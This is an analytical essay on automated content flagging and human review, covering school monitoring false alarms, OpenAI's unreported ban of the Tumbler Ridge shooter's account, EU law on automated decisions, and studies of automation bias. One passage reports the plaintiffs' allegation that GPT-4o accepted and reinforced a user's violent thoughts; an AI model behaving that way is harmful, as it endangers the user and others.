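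Tennessee has changed its rules twice since the girl's arrest. The General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 882*, in force from May 2024, required schools to assess whether a threat was "valid" and directors to report valid threats. But failing to report remained a separate crime, and both Hamilton County arrests came later that year. Lawmakers also made threatening mass violence at a school a felony, which increased the harm of a mistaken report.

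The second change, in force since July 2026, limits officials' reporting duty to credible threats, which the legislative tracker FastDemocracy summarises as those that lead someone to reasonably expect an act of mass violence. School officials can again dismiss a joke. However, ProPublica noted when the bill passed that police can still arrest a child without considering whether the threat is credible.

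### What the alerts contained

Companies that sell monitoring software rarely publish their false alarm rates, so most evidence comes from schools' own records. Lurye obtained school records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials dismissed almost two thirds of them, including over 200 that came from homework.

That leaves more than 400 incidents that officials considered real concerns, just over one in three of those flagged. That rate may be high enough to justify a quiet conversation with a counsellor, but not a search or an arrest. The figures also don't measure how many students in danger the software missed.

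Some false alarms had consequences before anyone checked them. Gaggle wrongly flagged photographs by students in an art class as containing nudity and deleted the files from their school accounts. The principal's office summoned the students, and those who had kept copies on their own devices could prove the mistake, but students without copies would have had no such proof. Mark had a similar difficulty when Google closed the account that held his records. The school district later adjusted Gaggle to reduce false alerts.

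The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to have people who pose a danger to themselves or others examined against their will.

These 72 cases could include both children whose lives were saved and children hospitalised needlessly. The published figures don't cover what doctors found or how the students fared afterwards. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. Even a correct alert can therefore do harm if the response is worse than a conversation with a parent or counsellor would have been.

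Lawrence received about as many alerts in a month as Polk County did in a year. The districts may have used different settings or counted different things, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how many alerts another school would get.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches. Several were student journalists who worried that officials could see their notes and sources. Administrators had agreed to exempt the journalists from monitoring, but the students say the district never honoured the agreement.

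The district replaced Gaggle that summer with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a vote by the school board. The district says it needs such software to comply with federal rules on children's internet safety. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the district had broken the state's open records law by failing to respond properly when students asked for records about the change. She also dismissed some claims by students who had already graduated, because the monitoring no longer affected them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*.

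The district must pay more than $113,000 towards the students' legal costs in the records dispute, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). The award doesn't settle whether the monitoring was lawful, and a jury trial is due in January 2027.

### The evidence that these systems protect children

The benefits are easier to document for image scanning. In 2021 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 29.3 million reports, mostly about images already in circulation. Its 40 analysts focused on unfamiliar images and alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims. The manager of its reporting line told the Times that Google's ability to find such images was an example of the system working properly. Some of these children might have remained in danger without a classifier that recognises new material.

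But the total counts potential victims, and it includes Mark's and Cassio's sons. A better measure would be how many of the children police later identified and protected, and how many of the families they cleared. Those numbers would help in estimating how many false accusations are made for each child rescued. Even if the benefits are as large as supporters believe, they are a stronger reason to scan and report than to refuse to correct a known mistake.

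The case for school monitoring rests mainly on what schools and companies say. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Lightspeed, another supplier, says its alerts help understaffed schools step in early. These accounts deserve some weight, because officials who read the messages and met the students had far more context than the software. But nobody can observe what a student would have done without the alert, so detecting a threat does not necessarily mean that the software prevented a death.

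No independent study has found that monitoring measurably reduces student suicide or violence, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, which carried findings by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times. A 2023 review by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Suicides are rare, so a single district would need many years of data to detect a change, and the lack of evidence doesn't prove that monitoring fails. Researchers could instead compare many similar districts that adopted the software at different times.

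Any benefit also depends on what happens after an alert. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, points out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. The response can also expose something the student wanted to keep private. According to a local advocate in Durham, North Carolina, a self-harm alert during a trial of Gaggle led to a student's family learning that the student was LGBTQ. The school board voted to stop using the software because it didn't want to damage students' trust in adults.

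## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a flagged account not reported to police

Tennessee's officials reported a joke under a law that punished failure to report. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, instead made its own rules about when to call the police. In June 2025 its software flagged a user's conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed them and the company banned the account, but it did not tell the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a community in northern British Columbia.

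### From the ban to the lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself.

The Wall Street Journal soon reported that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June and that some of its safety staff had urged the company to alert the authorities, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account and had not reported it. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

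Days later, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed suits on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

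*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the victims' cases dismissed, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. On 21 September the province itself sued in San Francisco because OpenAI allegedly made the decision at its California headquarters. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the province wants OpenAI to help pay for the recovery, including replacing the school. It also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

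### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

Both sides agree that software flagged the account, that people reviewed it, and that OpenAI banned the user without telling the police. They disagree about what the reviewers concluded and who made the decision. OpenAI's version comes mainly from a letter that O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, and from statements that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave to Bond.

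| Question | OpenAI's account | Plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| What did the review find? | No "credible and imminent planning" | A credible threat to real people, which investigators wanted to report to the Canadian police |
| Who decided not to report it? | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, took no part, and public relations played no role | Lehane or someone under him overruled the investigators, and Altman approved |
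| How did the user return? | She opened a second account, which the company's detection system missed | OpenAI only deactivated the first account and did not permanently block her |

The Journal's reporting supports the claim that some staff wanted to alert the police. The claim about Lehane is weaker. It appears in one of the complaints "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove from direct knowledge. Kwon calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and says the investigators report to Kwon himself.

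In late October, 정 (2026) noted in the South Korean legal column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that several central facts remained unproven, including how specific the conversations were and whether a report would have prevented the attack. The plaintiffs are seeking the chat logs and OpenAI's internal records. Without these documents, outsiders can't judge whether a careful reviewer should have recognised the danger.

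### One review with two thresholds

OpenAI's April post *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Classifiers, language models and other tools look for possible violations. When they flag a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate the case. Investigators assess escalated cases against a set of criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

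O'Leary describes a similar structure in the June 2025 review, where reviewers had two decisions to make after the automatic flag. They decided that the user had broken OpenAI's rules and, according to O'Leary, that the account should not be referred to the police.

OpenAI describes the bar for a referral to police as higher than the bar for a ban, but a referral also requires a different kind of judgement. The reviewer has to predict what the user is likely to do, whereas a ban depends on what the user wrote. A reviewer can be certain that a conversation breaks the rules and still think an attack is unlikely.

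Choosing thresholds by weighing the harm of each kind of error doesn't automatically make the threshold higher for a police referral than for a ban. A wrongful report does more harm than a wrongful ban, which is a reason for a higher threshold, but failing to report a future killer also does far more harm than leaving an abusive account open, which is a reason for a lower one.

The gap between the two thresholds left the public with little protection. A ban blocks only one account, and Van Rootselaar opened another, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

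### Why human review was not enough

Whether the plaintiffs or OpenAI are right, the software flagged a dangerous user and people reviewed the case. Adding another reviewer would not have solved the problem in either version. If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators reached the right conclusion but lacked the authority to act on it, like the Tennessee principal who reported a boy he did not consider a threat. The remedy would be to let investigators contact the police themselves. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied criteria that were too narrow, and the remedy is to change the criteria.

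O'Leary writes that OpenAI would report the same account under its current criteria, which recognise that a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. The change makes sense, because someone planning a shooting has little reason to tell a chatbot all three. But O'Leary wrote this knowing what the user had gone on to do, and the statement doesn't show how many harmless users OpenAI would also report under these criteria.

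She also writes that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Her letter is dated 16 days after the shooting, so this work seems to have started beforehand. She doesn't mention applying the new criteria to accounts already banned. Doing so could have led investigators to review this account again, depending on when the criteria changed.

The reviewers probably also lacked facts from outside the chat. A conversation may not reveal whether its writer can get a gun, has frightened classmates or is receiving psychiatric treatment. In asking the court to move the cases, OpenAI argued that the shooting involves local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, all of which might have been sources of the missing information. A referral would have let the police combine the conversations with what they could learn locally, as the San Francisco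 police did when they cleared Mark.

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a correct flag. In a separate lawsuit, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her. Her law firm, Edelson, which also represents many of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, says OpenAI's systems flagged the man for content about mass-casualty weapons and deactivated his account, but a human reviewer restored it. Prosecutors later charged him with four felonies, and he was found unfit to stand trial. This is the plaintiff's side of the case.

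### The dispute over a duty to warn

The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it recognised a danger and did not warn anyone. They also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because the model GPT-4o accepted and reinforced the user's violent thoughts. The second claim could succeed even if the court finds that OpenAI had no duty to call the police.

OpenAI's main defence to the first claim is that the conversations fell short of its threshold. But a company can't settle its legal duties by writing its own policy. As 정 explains, the court must decide whether the threshold met the legal standard of care.

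A duty based on what a company has detected gives companies an incentive not to look, because scanning conversations and employing reviewers may increase their responsibility. Reporting has legal risks too. Under South Korean law, for example, a company that voluntarily gives conversations to the police may have to show that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger. It could face a privacy claim if it reports and a negligence claim if it doesn't.

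A law could remove some of this uncertainty by requiring companies to report threats. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the shooting shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves. But a law that punished companies only for staying silent would encourage them to report too much, as Tennessee's law did with schools.

### What OpenAI has changed

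On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by place or outcome. The number therefore doesn't show how much the new criteria increased referrals.

OpenAI also announced milder responses. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents whose account is linked to their child's if it deactivates the child's account over violence. Each response can have its own threshold, since ending a novelist's chat by mistake does much less harm than sending the police to the novelist's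 home.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports as evidence. Rijo (2026) describes both in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he planned to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

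The Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began in June, so his referral can't be one of the 200. The referral may have saved a child's life, but the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police also lacked context, because the replies might show whether he was describing a plan, writing fiction or following the chatbot's suggestions.

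### How to tell whether the new threshold is better

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends. OpenAI already publishes comparable counts on its *Trust & transparency* page, including 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation for January to June 2026.

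To judge whether the decisions were good, readers would need to know, as well as the number of referrals, how many led police to a weapon, a plan or a victim in danger, and how many police closed without finding a threat. For the closed cases, the report should include what happened to the people referred, since a phone call does much less harm than weeks in detention. Police would have to give this information to OpenAI or an independent body.

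Missed threats are harder to count. OpenAI linked Van Rootselaar to her second account only after officials released her name, and it would probably never learn of a less publicised attack by a user it had decided not to report. Researchers could look for such cases, under strict privacy rules, by checking whether users whom OpenAI reviewed but did not report appear in later police records.

Without help from the police, OpenAI could apply its current criteria to every account it reviewed in the first half of 2025 and count how many people it would have reported. Suppose the total was 500, one of whom went on to kill. OpenAI would then have referred 499 other people for one chance to prevent an attack. If the police prevented the attack in only one such case in ten, OpenAI would have to refer about 5,000 people for each attack prevented. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could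 be much better or worse.

### Whether to report more users

The main argument for a lower threshold for reporting to police is that even a small chance of a mass shooting can justify a report, because missing a shooting is so much worse than making most mistaken reports. Police can also check facts that OpenAI can't, and they can close a case after a quiet inquiry. The argument seems strong for a conversation alarming enough to divide OpenAI's staff, especially since the ban had no effect outside ChatGPT.

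The case for reporting accounts to police becomes weaker as the threshold for reporting falls. People discuss violence with chatbots because they are writing fiction, studying history, reacting to the news or afraid of someone, and a lower threshold means more of them are reported. The families and students reported by mistake show how much harm a wrongful report can do. OpenAI also doesn't control how the police respond to a report, so a threshold that is reasonable where officers start with a conversation may be too low where they start with an arrest.

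Privacy is a separate objection, because reviewers have to read more private conversations even if they report very few. Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned chats and might report threats to the police. Some people frightened by their own violent thoughts may now hide them from a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help, but public anger doesn't show how many people have stopped asking for help.

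OpenAI doesn't automatically refer conversations about self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. But a suicidal user can also be a danger to others. Mother Jones describes Van Rootselaar as suicidal, and a reviewer who treated a similar user only as a suicide risk might not consider calling the police.

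## European law on human review of automated decisions

OpenAI wrote its own rules for how staff review flagged conversations. In the European Union, three laws regulate human review of some automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms, and the AI Act governs AI systems according to the risks of their intended use. None of them specifies how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how often reviewers should disagree with the automated decision.

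### The GDPR's limit on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the law's recitals, which are non-binding passages that help courts interpret it, gives the example of a website that automatically refuses a credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never objects.

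There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in. The rules are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation.

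The prohibition covers only "solely" automated decisions, but an organisation can't avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the authorities still treat the decision as solely automated. The guidelines explain what counts as token human review much more clearly than the GDPR itself does, but they don't bind the courts.

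### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, concerned a score that one company produced and another acted on. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors behind the score and their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

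The CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would usually be unable to get an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank usually couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

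A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 merely by passing its score to somebody who formally decides, because the test is how much the score influences the decision in practice. The court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated, so the court did not have to decide how much human review would take a decision outside Article 22. It left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

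The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments under which, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped this change, but negotiations were still under way in spring 2026.

### Complaints about a platform's decision

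Article 20 of the DSA applies when a user complains about a platform's moderation decision, such as hiding a comment or closing an account. Software can make the original decision without human involvement. If the complaint shows that the decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The platform must also give reasons for its answer and tell the user how else to challenge it.

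Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Griffin and Stallman argue that staff may supervise the complaints system as a whole without reading each complaint. They cite a recital that makes complaint-handling systems, rather than individual complaints, subject to human review.

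Griffin and Stallman also argue, on practical grounds, that giving moderators more complaints would probably lead to more rubber-stamping. Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators, who worked to demanding quotas. The two would have experts study representative samples of decisions instead, and keep individual human review for the most serious ones, such as shutting someone out of a platform completely.

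The practical argument is strong, but the legal one is less certain. Article 20(6) of the DSA prohibits decisions on complaints that rest solely on automated means. If experts check one complaint in a hundred, software alone still decides the other 99. A recital can't override an article's wording. The DSA doesn't define a token reviewer, but a platform whose staff approve the software's answer without reading the complaint would struggle to show that it handled the complaint diligently, which Article 20 also requires.

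The DSA and the GDPR can both apply to the same decision. The EDPB (2025), the joint board of Europe's data protection authorities, points out in its guidelines that finding and removing illegal content may involve processing personal data. An automatic account ban may therefore also have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Oversight of high-risk AI systems

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are part of regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, and others because their intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes certain uses in education, employment and law enforcement. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its summary of draft Commission guidelines that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list. An organisation therefore can't avoid the AI Act by hiring somebody to approve the output,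 though it might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way.

The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
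- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A person who watches the system and can step in may be enough, since nobody has to approve each output before it takes effect. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

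The organisation that uses a high-risk system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the organisation must tell them. An overseer with no power to reverse a verdict would clearly be a token human, but the Act is less clear about someone who has that power and never uses it.

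Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments postponing it took effect on 27 July 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that suppliers can follow to show that they comply. Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

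Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains which systems are high-risk, but it isn't binding and leaves explanation of the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14 based on the 2024 version of the Act.

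### A teacher who confirms alerts in ten seconds

In a hypothetical example, a state school in the EU uses a classifier to rate messages pupils send through their school accounts. When a message scores above a threshold, a teacher sees it and spends about ten seconds confirming or dismissing the alert. If the teacher confirms a threat, the school suspends the pupil.

The DSA probably doesn't apply to the school's message system, which is private, because it defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public. If a pupil posted the same words on a social network and lost their account, they could complain to the network under Article 20.

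The AI Act's oversight rules probably don't apply either. The education uses in Annex III, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, include detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* includes, among its examples of systems that are not high-risk under this heading, software that alerts staff to bullying or harassment outside tests. The example mentions hallways and cafeterias, not messages, but the Commission's reasoning, that such software is for safety and doesn't assess academic performance, applies equally to messages.

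This answer would change if the school used the classifier to catch cheating in exams. The system would then be high-risk, and the school could take on the supplier's legal duties because it had changed the system's intended purpose. Oddly, the law requires more oversight for software that detects exam cheating than for software that can get a pupil suspended over a private joke.

Article 22 of the GDPR is the most likely of the three to apply. A suspension almost certainly affects a pupil significantly, but an alert that only leads to a talk with a counsellor may not. It is unclear whether a decision is solely automated when a teacher confirms it.

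The school would argue that the teacher reads every flagged message and can dismiss any alert. Ten seconds may be enough to spot an obvious mistake, such as an alert about a quotation from *Macbeth*. But it isn't enough to read the surrounding conversation, which would have revealed the joke in the Tennessee case, or to ask the pupil what they meant. The 2018 guidelines recommend that the reviewer consider all the relevant data, and a teacher who does neither of these things has not done so.

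The pupil could also rely on the SCHUFA case and argue that the score is itself the decision because the school draws strongly on it. Suppose the teacher confirmed 490 of the previous year's 500 alerts, which is close to the "almost all cases" in which banks followed SCHUFA's score. The school could reply that the classifier is accurate, so a careful teacher would usually agree with it. Someone could settle the question by rereading a sample of the confirmed alerts with the full conversations. If half of them were jokes, the teacher had mostly been following the score.

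This argument is also harder to make if the supplier only runs the software on the school's instructions. SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, each legally responsible for its own use of the data, whereas the school would be responsible for both the score and the suspension. It couldn't claim that another company holds the explanation, so the gap in protection that concerned the CJEU would be smaller. The judgment doesn't settle whether the same reasoning would apply in that case.

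If Article 22 applies, the school needs one of the exceptions. It has no contract with the pupil that makes automated suspensions necessary, and consent is doubtful because a pupil who needs a school account can't easily refuse. That leaves national law, which would have to authorise the practice and provide safeguards, including a chance for the pupil to contest the suspension. The recital that mentions credit applications also advises against such decisions about children. Stricter rules on sensitive data would apply to messages about self-harm or sexuality.

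Even if a court found that the teacher's check was enough to take the decision outside Article 22, the school would still have to follow the rest of the GDPR, which requires organisations to use personal data fairly and keep it accurate.

### Whether it is enough for a person to be present

Critics argue that these laws require a person to be present but don't require any test of whether that person changes outcomes. Griffin and Stallman object to rules that only require someone to confirm an algorithm's decision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a post on the law firm blog In Principle, describes the AI Act's aims as clear but the specific duties of organisations that use AI as much less clear.

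Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, focus on the requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias. The Act makes suppliers responsible for enabling this awareness, but the bias also depends on conditions suppliers don't control, such as how much time the overseer has. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly, and propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

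The ten-second check illustrates their concern. Even if Article 14 applied, the supplier could warn about automation bias in the manual, and the school could train the teacher and give them full power to dismiss alerts. Both could then claim to have complied even if the teacher still confirmed nearly every alert.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", to prevent or minimise risks. A regulator could argue that oversight which never catches an error isn't effective. The support that Article 26 requires could include enough time to read a conversation. The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms to reverse unjustified decisions and publish how many they reversed after complaints. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU considered how banks used the scores as well as who formally made the decision.

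This reply works better for the SCHUFA case than for the AI Act, which gives no measure of effectiveness. None of the provisions discussed here explicitly requires an organisation to test whether its reviewers notice mistakes, for example by mixing known false alarms into their work. Counting reversals is not enough, because a platform may reverse few decisions either because its software is accurate or because its reviewers are careless. A regulator could still ask for such tests as evidence that oversight is effective, and the standards bodies could include them in their unfinished standards.

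## Whether a human reviewer corrects the errors

European law, like most policies on human oversight, assumes that a competent person will notice when software is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption in courts, child protection offices, recruitment and laboratory games. Reviewers corrected errors in some of these settings and made decisions worse in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether they had information the software lacked.

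### Four reasons to involve a person

The most common argument for human review is that a person can find the missing context. A reviewer can read the messages above a flagged joke or ask a doctor about a photograph. This only helps if the reviewer can get those facts and has time to look at them. Google's reviewers had the fathers' photographs but not the medical reason for them.

Another argument for human review is that somebody should answer for the decision. That person must understand the case well enough to explain the outcome, and must have been free to decide otherwise. A reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends can't explain the outcome, even if they accept the blame for it.

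Accused people also need someone they can talk to. A reviewer can listen to an explanation that the classifier never received, but this helps only if the accused person can reach the reviewer and the reviewer can reverse the decision. The Australian mother whose son uploaded a video reached Google's agents, but they treated her explanation as irrelevant.

Finally, a human reviewer can stop a faulty classifier from repeating the same mistake in every similar case. A reviewer who sees several medical photographs in a week may realise that something is wrong. To do this, the reviewer must see enough cases to notice the pattern and have a way to get the software corrected or switched off.

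*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer needs to be effective: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and intentions that suit the role. The Tennessee school principal, for example, had the knowledge but believed he lacked the power.

### How much a reviewer can improve precision

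In the earlier example of a platform with a million items, the classifier flagged 99 harmful items and about 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer judges every flagged item independently, rejects 90% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 94 true flags and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises from 9% to about 48%, but the reviewer also clears about five harmful items.

Suppose the reviewer follows the machine 80% of the time and judges independently in the other 20%. Of the 1,000 false flags, the reviewer upholds 800 without really checking them and another 20 by mistake. Precision reaches only about 11%.

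| Share of flags approved without independent judgement | True flags kept | False flags kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| 20% | 95 | 280 | 25% |
| 50% | 97 | 550 | 15% |
| 80% | 98 | 820 | 11% |
| 100% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

A reviewer who checks four flags out of five carefully and defers to the classifier on the rest achieves about half the precision of one who checks every flag carefully.

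Careful review by one person is still not enough for a severe sanction, because about half of the remaining flags are false. A second reviewer of the same quality would leave 89 true flags and 10 false ones, or 90% precision. But this assumes the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both look at the same photograph without the medical records, they will probably make the same mistake.

### Evidence that people defer or override at the wrong time

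In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

A rule that only requires a person to make the final decision encourages the token reviews that the GDPR guidelines warn against. It also changes nothing in courts and welfare offices where a person already makes that decision.

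Discretion is a stronger safeguard in theory, but reviewers often use it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges made the opposite mistake by frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

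Policies that ask for meaningful review usually expect the reviewer to be able to disagree with the system, to understand it and to consider all the relevant information. Green replies that the judges could already disagree, that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system.

He also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges consider the score when sentencing, then upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge.

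More recent evidence from Europe also suggests that reviewers have trouble telling good advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. Careful reviewers should have rejected the biased advice more often, although the 55% includes cases where people would have agreed with the advice anyway. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

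Other studies report much higher rates of agreement. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, describes a study in which recruiters nearly always followed biased recommendations. Experts can also be misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

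Many of Green's examples concern predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But a reviewer of a flagged message can often tell whether the flag is correct by reading the rest of the conversation. Green's conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is therefore less certain when the reviewer can find the missing information.

### When people and machines do better together

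Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. For each, they compared a person working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. They expressed the difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

On average, people and software together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23, but better than people alone, by 0.64. An organisation that can't legally let software decide may care more about the second figure.

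The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One study in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
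| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review won't know which of the AI's answers to reject.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, they again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. Explanations had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, but here they were associated with larger improvements over people alone.

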